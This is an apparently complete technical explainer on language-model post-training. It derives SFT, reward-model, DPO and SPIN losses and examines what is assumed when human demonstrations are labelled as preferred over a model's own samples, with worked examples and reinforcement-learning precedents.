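# Treating human demonstrations as preferred over a language model's own samples

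## Demonstrations, comparisons and the losses that train on them

A demonstration is an example of how a language model should respond to a prompt, usually written by a person but sometimes by a stronger model. The standard way to train on demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability the model assigns to them. Other methods train on comparisons, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the one a judge preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response.

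Several methods turn demonstrations into comparisons. They have the model write its own response to the demonstration's prompt, then pair the two and label the demonstration as the chosen response, without a judge evaluating the pair. A related group of methods trains on comparisons and adds an SFT loss on demonstrations. Both groups use a few formulas borrowed from ordinary fine-tuning.

### The model as a policy

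A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ with $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

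Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_1$ to $y_T$ for the tokens of the response. The letter $\pi$ and the word "policy" come from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the full response as the trajectory.

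Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A 30-token response with a log-probability of −42 averages −1.4 per token, which corresponds to a per-token probability of about one in four.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Write $\pi_E$ for the distribution of responses that the demonstrators would give. SFT minimises the average negative log-probability of their responses under the model:

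$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over prompts and demonstrations. The same parameters also minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two coincide. For a single prompt,

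$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left[\log \pi_E(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first term depends only on the demonstrators, so changing the model doesn't affect it. The second term, including its minus sign, is the SFT loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, SFT would produce a model that writes exactly as the demonstrators do.

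Both averages are taken over the demonstrators' responses. The divergence grows very large when the model gives almost no probability to responses that demonstrators write, so SFT tends towards a distribution that covers everything in the demonstrations (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). The loss contains no term for what the model would write, so a bad response that the model often produces loses probability under SFT only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one.

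### Comparisons and reward models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT on demonstrations and then on comparisons. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and ran SFT on their demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked four to nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons of one model output with another. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the labels are quite noisy.

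The usual way to get from noisy labels to a score is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x, y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each judge perceives an option's true reward plus a random error and picks the option with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the formula above.

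The assumption that rewards lie on a single scale means they cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Zeng and colleagues give the example of three people who each rank three responses consistently but in different orders. Two thirds of the group prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs the reward. Fitting it means finding the parameters $\phi$ that make the observed labels most probable. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

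$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all of those rewards doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues used this to shift their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

The next step trains the policy to write responses that score well. Maximising the score alone invites trouble, because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it saw in training. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model that came out of SFT:

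$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. Unlike in SFT, the averages are over the policy's own responses. InstructGPT was trained on this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses from the policy, scores them and updates the policy. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the model trained on demonstrations alone.

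### Direct preference optimization

That objective has an exact solution. Put the reward and the penalty under one average, divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\right]$$

Now define $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$, the constant that makes the following expression a proper probability distribution:

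$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise then equals $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each, and one has a reward one point higher, $\pi^*$ gives the better response a probability of 73% when $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.99% when $\beta = 0.1$.

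The formula is no use as a recipe, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size that Llama 3 uses, there are about $10^{153}$ sequences of 30 tokens. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

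The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is identical for both responses and cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and the reward-model loss turns into a loss on the policy itself, the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss:

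$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

The implicit reward is $\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is positive if the response $y$ is more probable under the policy than under the reference model, and negative if it is less probable. DPO therefore fits a reward model, but the policy itself serves as the reward model, and training requires neither a separate reward network nor sampling.

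Each DPO training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_w))$. Pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. In their test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred the DPO model's summary to a human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. DPO spread quickly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used it or a variant.

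### One loss by hand

This example uses a single comparison with $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues (they used 0.5 for the summaries). Training has changed the log-probabilities as follows.

| Response | Log-probability under the reference model | Log-probability under the policy | Log ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −43 | −45 | −2 | −0.2 |

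The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4, so the loss is −log σ(0.4) ≈ −log 0.599 ≈ 0.513. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero, σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The chosen response is now $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as it was then, and the rejected one is less probable by the same factor, yet the loss has fallen by only about a quarter. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same changes in probability would give a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy has to move from the reference model to reach a given loss.

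The loss depends only on the margin. If the chosen log-probability had dropped from −42 to −44 and the rejected one from −43 to −49, the log ratios would be −2 and −6. The margin would still be 0.4 and the loss 0.513, even though the chosen response had become less probable. Lambert counts this pattern, known as likelihood displacement, among the core issues of DPO, though he says its exact effect in practice is not well known. Likelihood displacement is one reason to add a supervised term to the loss.

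Any probability that a response loses moves to other responses. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible responses, in which the reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third zero. The data consist of one comparison, with the first response chosen and the second rejected. Any policy that gives the first response some probability and the second none minimises the DPO loss, even if it gives most of the probability to the third response, which does not appear in the data. The exact solution $\pi^*$ gives the third response zero probability, because it multiplies the reference model's probability, which is zero. DPO loses this constraint when it replaces $\pi^*$ with a freely trainable policy.

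### Demonstrations without rejected responses

DPO needs a chosen and a rejected response for every prompt, but a set of demonstrations supplies only one response per prompt. Rafailov and colleagues remark that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Collecting them still requires a human or machine judge, however, and many developers who have demonstrations have no comparisons for the same prompts.

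The model can supply the missing rejected response. Sampling one for each prompt takes only computing time, and no one has to label anything if the demonstration always counts as the chosen response. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* to build SPIN, which repeats this step against the model's own earlier outputs. They started from a model that had already been through SFT and noticed that its responses still fell short of the demonstrations, even though further SFT on the same data didn't help or made the model worse.

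One of their pairs is about how commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstrator admits to having no current data and writes that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The model's own response states that 55% of commuters drive and gives no source. SFT would train only on the cautious answer, raising its probability, whereas a preference loss would directly penalize the invented statistic.

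### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy when the responses come from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise. Zhao and colleagues count demonstrations, a teacher's outputs and responses saved from earlier versions of the model as off-policy, which makes SFT an off-policy method. They distinguish this from whether training is offline or online, which depends on whether the dataset stays fixed or keeps growing. DPO in its usual form is offline and mostly off-policy, since even samples drawn from the model at the start become off-policy once training changes the model. Developers can replace them with a new batch after each update, a method that *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses as on-policy DPO.

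When a demonstration is paired with the model's own sample, the rejected response is on-policy, or nearly so, and lowering its probability affects text the model actually writes. The chosen response is off-policy and may be quite improbable under the model. Rafailov and colleagues addressed a similar mismatch, which arose when their comparisons came from an unknown model, by first running SFT on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model.

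Researchers disagree about how much the origin of the responses matters. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, DPO on EuroLLM-9B's own generations beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. When the generations came from a different model, aya-3B, scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. The paper attributes the difference to the data's origin rather than its quality, but switching to a smaller generator could well change both.

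According to Lambert, work around Tülu 3, an open model of late 2024, indicated that some of the responses should come from the model in training. But in 2025 the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 took their chosen responses from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and their rejected ones from its 0.6-billion-parameter version. Their rationale, called Delta Learning, is that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than their source. Neither response in those pairs is on-policy, so preference training does not strictly require a rejected response from the model itself.

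## What is assumed when a demonstration is labelled as preferred

Labelling a demonstration as preferred without a judge rests on an assumption about the demonstrators, which comes in a weak and a strong version. The weak version is a claim about averages. With $r$ for the true quality of a response and $\pi$ for the model that supplies the samples, it states that demonstrators do at least as well as the model on average:

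$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left[r(x, y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y')\right]$$

The strong version is a claim about every pair, namely that each demonstration is at least as good as each own sample for the same prompt:

$$r(x, y) \;\ge\; r(x, y') \quad \text{for every demonstration } y \text{ and every own sample } y'$$

The strong claim implies the weak one, but not vice versa. Suppose the demonstrators' answers to a prompt all have quality 0, while the model's answers have quality 1 nine times out of ten and −20 the tenth time. The model's average is −1.1, so the weak claim is true, yet the demonstration is the worse response in 90% of pairs. In a less extreme case, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the demonstrators' mean is one point higher. The demonstration is then better in about 76% of pairs, so almost a quarter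 of the labels are wrong.

The methods tend to rest on the argument that demonstrations are better than the model's samples on average, but they train the model as if every demonstration were better than every sample. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) propose DITTO, which adapts a model to one person from fewer than ten demonstrations. They assume that no policy has a higher expected reward than the demonstrator, and on that basis label every demonstration as preferred to every sample. They acknowledge that these comparisons are "derived from policies instead of individual examples" and defend them by citing their success in earlier work on reinforcement learning.

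The premise that the demonstrator's policy has the highest expected reward is better read loosely, as saying that the demonstrator usually writes well, which supports only the weak claim. Taken literally, it would make all the labels correct, because a policy can have the highest expected reward only if it always writes a best response. But nothing could then score higher than the demonstrations, and the same paper includes a result on when DITTO surpasses the demonstrator.

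In SPIN, Chen and colleagues first look for a scoring function that maximises how far the demonstrations' average score exceeds the samples' average score. At this stage, it doesn't matter which sample is paired with which demonstration. But the gap can grow without limit and drive the samples' scores towards minus infinity, so they instead apply a logistic loss to the gap within each pair. They made this change for numerical stability, and it commits the method to labelling the demonstration as preferred in every pair.

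Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that for a nontrivial share of prompts, the demonstration may be no better than the model's response, or partly worse. They worry that the implicit reward then overfits to labels that reflect no difference in quality.

### Precedents in reinforcement learning

The earlier work comes from games and simulated robots, where a demonstration is a recording of someone performing the task. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games without access to the score. They first trained each agent to imitate an expert game tester, then collected comparisons between roughly 1.7-second clips of the agent's play and fitted a reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry loss. In most runs, a program that read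 the game's score, rather than a person, provided the labels.

Only one version of the experiment included demonstrations in the comparisons, and only at the start. Under the full schedule, the first batch of 500 pairs contained 1,000 clips of the agent's play. The researchers paired each of these clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and automatically labelled the demonstration as preferred. This added 1,000 comparisons to the first 500. Another 6,300 labels followed during training, none of them automatic.

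Many of the automatic labels were probably wrong as judgments of single pairs, because the demonstration clip could come from any point in the game. In games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, two short clips often contain no points, so the accurate label would be a tie. Even so, the automatic labels improved results in Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, where agents struggle to find points by trial and error. They made no significant difference in most other games and worsened results in Breakout. The tester averaged only 38 points there and never tunnelled behind the wall of bricks, a high-scoring tactic. An agent trained on the full set of comparisons without demonstrations reached about 100.

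*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) compares demonstrations with one another. Its method, T-REX, takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best, fits a reward model to the ranking and trains an agent on that reward. With 12 ranked demonstrations per game, the agent outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games.

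T-REX also worked with a fair number of wrong labels. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it was relatively robust with up to about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. Paid crowdworkers comparing the Atari demonstrations got between 12% and 37% of pairs wrong, depending on the game, and the agent still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, does without anyone to rank the demonstrations. It works as follows:

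1. Train a policy to imitate the demonstrator.
2. Make noisy versions of that policy, which take a random action some fraction of the time.
3. Run each version several times, and label every run with less noise as preferred to every run with more.
4. Fit a reward model to these labels and train an agent on it.

The third step relies on performance falling on average as noise increases, which the researchers checked on nine tasks. But the labels compare single runs, so D-REX, like DITTO, uses a difference in averages to decide which member of a pair is better. Its agents beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, counting the best of three training runs. The exception was Pong, where the agent scored −9.5 against the demonstrations' average of 3.7. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) cautions that more noise may not always mean worse performance in more complex domains.

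Brown and colleagues also prove that the agent will surpass the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance by more than the combined error in the learned reward and in the policy trained on it. Wrong labels can add to the error in the reward, so the theorem does not independently support the labelling.

Shaikh and colleagues cite D-REX as their precedent, but it's an imperfect one. All its runs come from versions of one policy that differ only in noise level, so noise causes any systematic difference between two runs being compared. A demonstrator and a language model differ in many ways, some of which have nothing to do with quality.

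### The scoring function that minimises the loss

It is possible to work out exactly what the pairwise logistic loss rewards when demonstrations always win. Fix a prompt, leave it out of the notation, and let $f(y)$ be the score of a response:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E,\; y' \sim \pi}\left[\log \sigma\big(f(y) - f(y')\big)\right]$$

Now take two particular responses, $a$ and $b$. They can form a comparison in two ways. With probability $\pi_E(a)\,\pi(b)$, the demonstrator writes $a$ and the model writes $b$, so $a$ wins. With probability $\pi_E(b)\,\pi(a)$, the roles are reversed and $b$ wins. Writing $d$ for $f(a) - f(b)$, the two cases together contribute

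$$-\,\pi_E(a)\,\pi(b)\,\log \sigma(d) \;-\; \pi_E(b)\,\pi(a)\,\log \sigma(-d)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(d)$ equals the share of these comparisons that $a$ wins:

$$\sigma(d) = \frac{\pi_E(a)\,\pi(b)}{\pi_E(a)\,\pi(b) + \pi_E(b)\,\pi(a)}$$

Solving for $d$ gives

$$d = \log \frac{\pi_E(a)}{\pi(a)} - \log \frac{\pi_E(b)}{\pi(b)}$$

A single function meets this condition for all pairs at once, so it minimises the whole loss. With the prompt back in the notation, it is

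$$f^*(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ can be anything, as in the reward-model loss. The fraction is the density ratio, which is the response's probability under the demonstrators' distribution divided by its probability under the model's. The derivation assumes unlimited data, a scoring function that can take any shape, and two distributions that cover the same responses.

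True quality, $r$, does not appear in the result. The score measures how typical a response is of the demonstrators rather than of the model. Chen and colleagues describe SPIN's score similarly, as a degree of belief that the response came from the data rather than the model.

To see how this differs from quality, imagine a prompt that asks for a proof, with three possible responses.

| Response | Probability under demonstrators | Probability under model | Density ratio | Score |
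|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct algebraic proof | 65% | 30% | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Correct geometric proof | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Flawed proof | 25% | 30% | 0.83 | −0.18 |

The demonstrators are right 75% of the time and the model 70%, so the weak claim holds. But the flawed proof scores higher than the correct geometric one, because the model writes geometric proofs four times as often as the demonstrators do. A stylistic habit more common in the demonstrators' writing than in the model's would raise a score in the same way.

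This is a problem only when someone treats the score as a measure of quality. For pure imitation, the label only needs to record who wrote which response, and it does so correctly in every pair. If the model learns to write exactly as the demonstrators do, every density ratio is 1, all responses get the same score, and there is nothing left to learn.

### When the density ratio equals quality

The density ratio does track quality if demonstrators choose their responses in a particular way. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two responses on display. In a demonstration, they are all the responses that the person could have given, and the person chooses each one with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

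$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, r(x, y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\kappa\, r(x, y')}}$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ expresses how reliably the person picks better options. Substituting this into the formula for $f^*$ gives

$$f^*(x, y) = \kappa\, r(x, y) - \log \pi(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

So even with demonstrators of this kind, the score is quality minus the model's own log-probability. The second term cancels out when responses are compared only if the model gives them all the same probability, which no trained language model does. Otherwise the score favours responses the model rarely writes. If two responses are equally good but the model writes one a hundred times less often, that one scores 4.6 points higher.

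The unwanted term disappears under a different assumption:

$$\pi_E(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\kappa\, r(x, y)}$$

Demonstrators now write as the model does, except that they produce better responses more often. The score becomes $\kappa\, r(x, y)$ plus a constant, which is quality up to a change of scale. The demonstrators' distribution has the same form as the optimal policy $\pi^*$ behind DPO, with the sampling model as the reference model and $\kappa = 1/\beta$. This assumption requires any two equally good responses to have the same density ratio, whatever their wording or approach. The two correct proofs in the table violate it, with ratios of 2.17 and 0.25. Ranking responses correctly, without measuring how much better one is than another, only requires the density ratio to rise with quality.

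Neither assumption makes the strong claim true, since a demonstrator with a finite $\kappa$ sometimes writes a poor response. In the model of Jeon and colleagues, each demonstration beats every alternative only in the limit as $\kappa$ goes to infinity, where the person always picks a best option.

Nobody observes which options a demonstrator considered, so a learner may assume the wrong ones. A contractor with ten minutes for a prompt might consider three or four answers. If a better answer never came to mind, the contractor's not writing it is no evidence against it.

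The preferred label is easier to justify when the demonstration is an edit. When a person improves on a robot's movement, Jeon and colleagues treat the original and the improved version as the only options, so the correction is a comparison between the two. Someone who rewrites a model's draft has also seen both texts. Participants in DITTO's user study edited drafts by GPT-4, but DITTO samples new responses from the model being trained to use as the rejected ones, so the participants never compared their emails with those responses.

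### Certain labels for uncertain comparisons

Labelling every demonstration as the winner also removes any information about how often demonstrations are better. Suppose the demonstration is truly better in 70% of pairs, a judge labels all the pairs honestly, and a single number $\Delta$ has to describe the reward gap between demonstrations and samples. The average loss is

$$-\,0.7 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

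If the demonstration is preferred over the model's sample 70% of the time, the expected loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, which gives a score gap of $\Delta = \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. If the demonstration is always labelled as preferred, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, which keeps falling as the gap widens.

| Reward gap | Loss with honest labels | Loss when demonstrations always win |
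|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 0.611 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 1.507 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 3.000 | 0.00005 |

In the earlier derivation, the score gap between two responses stayed finite because either response could be the demonstration. A finite dataset of long responses almost never contains the same pair with the roles reversed, so a large network can learn to score every demonstration above every sample. The dataset is then separable, and doubling all the scores always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimises it. The 30% of pairs in which the sample was better don't limit the gap, because they carry the same label as the rest. Only early stopping or another term in the loss can limit it.

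To guard against errors in their labels, Ibarz and colleagues assumed that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time and replaced each predicted probability $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$. This caps the loss on any one pair at about 3, so a few wrong labels can't dominate training. But if the demonstration is labelled as preferred in every pair, the loss still falls as the gap in predicted reward widens. As a second precaution, they penalised the square of the predicted rewards, which keeps the gap finite.

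Another solution is to set the size of the gap in advance. Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, describe imitation as a game in which one player learns a reward that respects a set of rankings and the other learns a policy that maximises this reward. They define the rankings by expected reward, so each one is openly a claim about averages. Their loss uses squared errors to pull the reward for the agent's behaviour towards 0 and the reward for the expert's towards a chosen number $k$. Applied to responses, the reward that minimises it is

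$$R^*(x, y) = k \cdot \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_E(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)}$$

This always lies between 0 and $k$, so the gaps are no longer unlimited. But it increases with the density ratio, so it ranks responses in the same order as before. With $k = 1$, the algebraic proof gets 0.68, the flawed proof 0.45 and the geometric proof 0.20.

Correcting that order takes information that demonstrations don't contain. The D-REX paper includes a proof that a reward function can make the expert's policy optimal and still give equal value to two other policies of very different quality. Sikchi and colleagues note that even unlimited expert data cannot establish a complete ranking of behaviours, whereas comparisons can, so their method also accepts rankings between pairs of non-expert behaviours. For the prompt about the proof, a judge would compare the geometric proof with the flawed one.

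## Self-play fine-tuning against the model's own earlier outputs

SPIN, a method by Chen and colleagues, trains a language model in rounds, treating demonstrations as preferred over the model's own samples. Each round makes the demonstrations more probable relative to those samples. This changes the model's outputs, so the old samples no longer reflect where it falls short of the demonstrators, and SPIN draws new ones.

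Write $\pi_0$ for a model that has already been through SFT and $\pi_t$ for the model after $t$ rounds. The next round works as follows:

1. Sample one response from $\pi_t$ for every prompt in the demonstration dataset.
2. Pair each sample with the demonstration for the same prompt, and label the demonstration as chosen.
3. Starting from $\pi_t$, train a new model $\pi_{t+1}$ to tell the demonstrations from the samples.
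4. Put a copy of $\pi_{t+1}$ in the place of $\pi_t$ and return to the first step.

The term "self-play" comes from game programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which improve by playing against copies of themselves. SPIN always treats the demonstration as the winner, whereas the rules decide who wins a game of Go. As the model improves, its samples become harder to distinguish from the demonstrations, which stay the same in every round. Chen and colleagues liken this to curriculum learning, which moves from easy training examples to difficult ones.

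### From a two-player game to one loss

The third step seems to give the new model two jobs, recognising demonstrations and writing better responses. Chen and colleagues describe these as the jobs of two players in a game, then show that one model can do both.

The main player chooses a scoring function $f$ that separates the two sources. In the simplest version of the game, it maximises the value gap, which is the difference between the average scores:

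$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left[f(x, y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\left[f(x, y')\right]$$

If scores must lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best choice is $R$ for every response that the demonstrators write more often than the model does and $-R$ for every response they write less often. Li and colleagues use this to show that the linear version of SPIN minimises the total variation distance between the demonstrators' distribution and the model's, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. SPIN itself uses the logistic loss instead of the linear one.

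The opponent is the model that writes the responses. It tries to earn a high score from the main player's new function, $f_{t+1}$, while paying a penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[f_{t+1}(x, y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_t(y \mid x)\big)$$

This is the objective behind DPO, with the score as the reward, $\lambda$ in the role of $\beta$, and $\pi_t$ as the reference model. It therefore has the same kind of exact solution:

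$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{f_{t+1}(x, y)/\lambda}$$

Playing the game literally would mean training a scoring network and then a policy in every round. Generative adversarial networks work in roughly this way, with one network producing examples and another trying to tell them from real ones. SPIN avoids the second network by allowing only scores of the form

$$f_\theta(x, y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

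For such a score, $e^{f_\theta/\lambda}$ is simply $\pi_\theta / \pi_t$. Multiplying it by $\pi_t$ leaves $\pi_\theta$, which already sums to one, so the opponent's best policy is the model that defines the score. Training the main player thus produces the next opponent at no extra cost. Substituting this score into the logistic loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_E,\; y' \sim \pi_t}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

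### How SPIN differs from DPO

Within a round, the loss is identical to the DPO loss, with demonstrations as the chosen responses and samples from the reference model as the rejected ones. An engineer with working DPO code only needs to add a sampling step and replace the reference model after each round.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless call SPIN and DPO fundamentally different. DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model, while SPIN starts from the value gap. SPIN also allows any convex, decreasing loss and resembles DPO only when that loss is logistic.

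A more practical difference is that DPO keeps the reference model fixed, so $\beta$ limits how far the final policy can profitably move from it. SPIN replaces the reference model after every round, so $\lambda$ limits the size of one step, and the policy can move much further over several rounds. DPO also trains towards a policy that favours whatever the judge preferred, while SPIN trains towards the demonstrators' own distribution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that matching the demonstrators puts a ceiling on the model's performance.

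### What the theorems prove

Theorem 5.2 in the SPIN paper concerns when the loop can stop. It assumes that the loss $\ell$ is convex, never increases and has a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrators' distribution exactly. The theorem has two parts:

- If $\pi_t$ equals the demonstrators' distribution, then $\pi_t$ minimises the loss for any $\lambda \ge 0$, so another round has nothing to improve.
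- If $\pi_t$ differs from the demonstrators' distribution, then for some suitably chosen $\lambda$, $\pi_t$ does not minimise the loss.

The proof of the first part uses symmetry. When both responses come from the same distribution, swapping them leaves the average loss unchanged. A nonzero margin lowers the loss in one order and raises it in the other, and because the loss is convex, the increase is at least as large as the decrease. A margin of zero therefore minimizes the average loss, and $\pi_t$ already achieves it. The proof of the second part compares staying at $\pi_t$ with moving directly to the demonstrators' distribution, and shows that the move lowers the loss when $\lambda$ is small enough.

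The suitable $\lambda$ may depend on the current model, so this is weaker than the remark that follows it, according to which optimisation stops only at the demonstrators' distribution. A short calculation, which the paper does not include, partly closes the gap. At the start of a round $\pi_\theta = \pi_t$, both log ratios are zero, and the gradient of the logistic version is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\right]\Big)$$

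The second average is zero because a model's probabilities sum to one, which leaves $\lambda/2$ times the SFT gradient. So if SFT could still improve $\pi_t$ through a small change in its parameters, SPIN could too, for any positive $\lambda$. SPIN's first step in each round is therefore, on average, a small SFT step. The methods diverge afterwards, as $\pi_\theta$ moves away from the model that generated the samples and the loss gives the pairs different weights.

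Theorem 5.4 describes where a whole round ends. It covers only the logistic loss, and it assumes that training reaches the global minimum and that the model can represent the resulting distribution. Under those conditions,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

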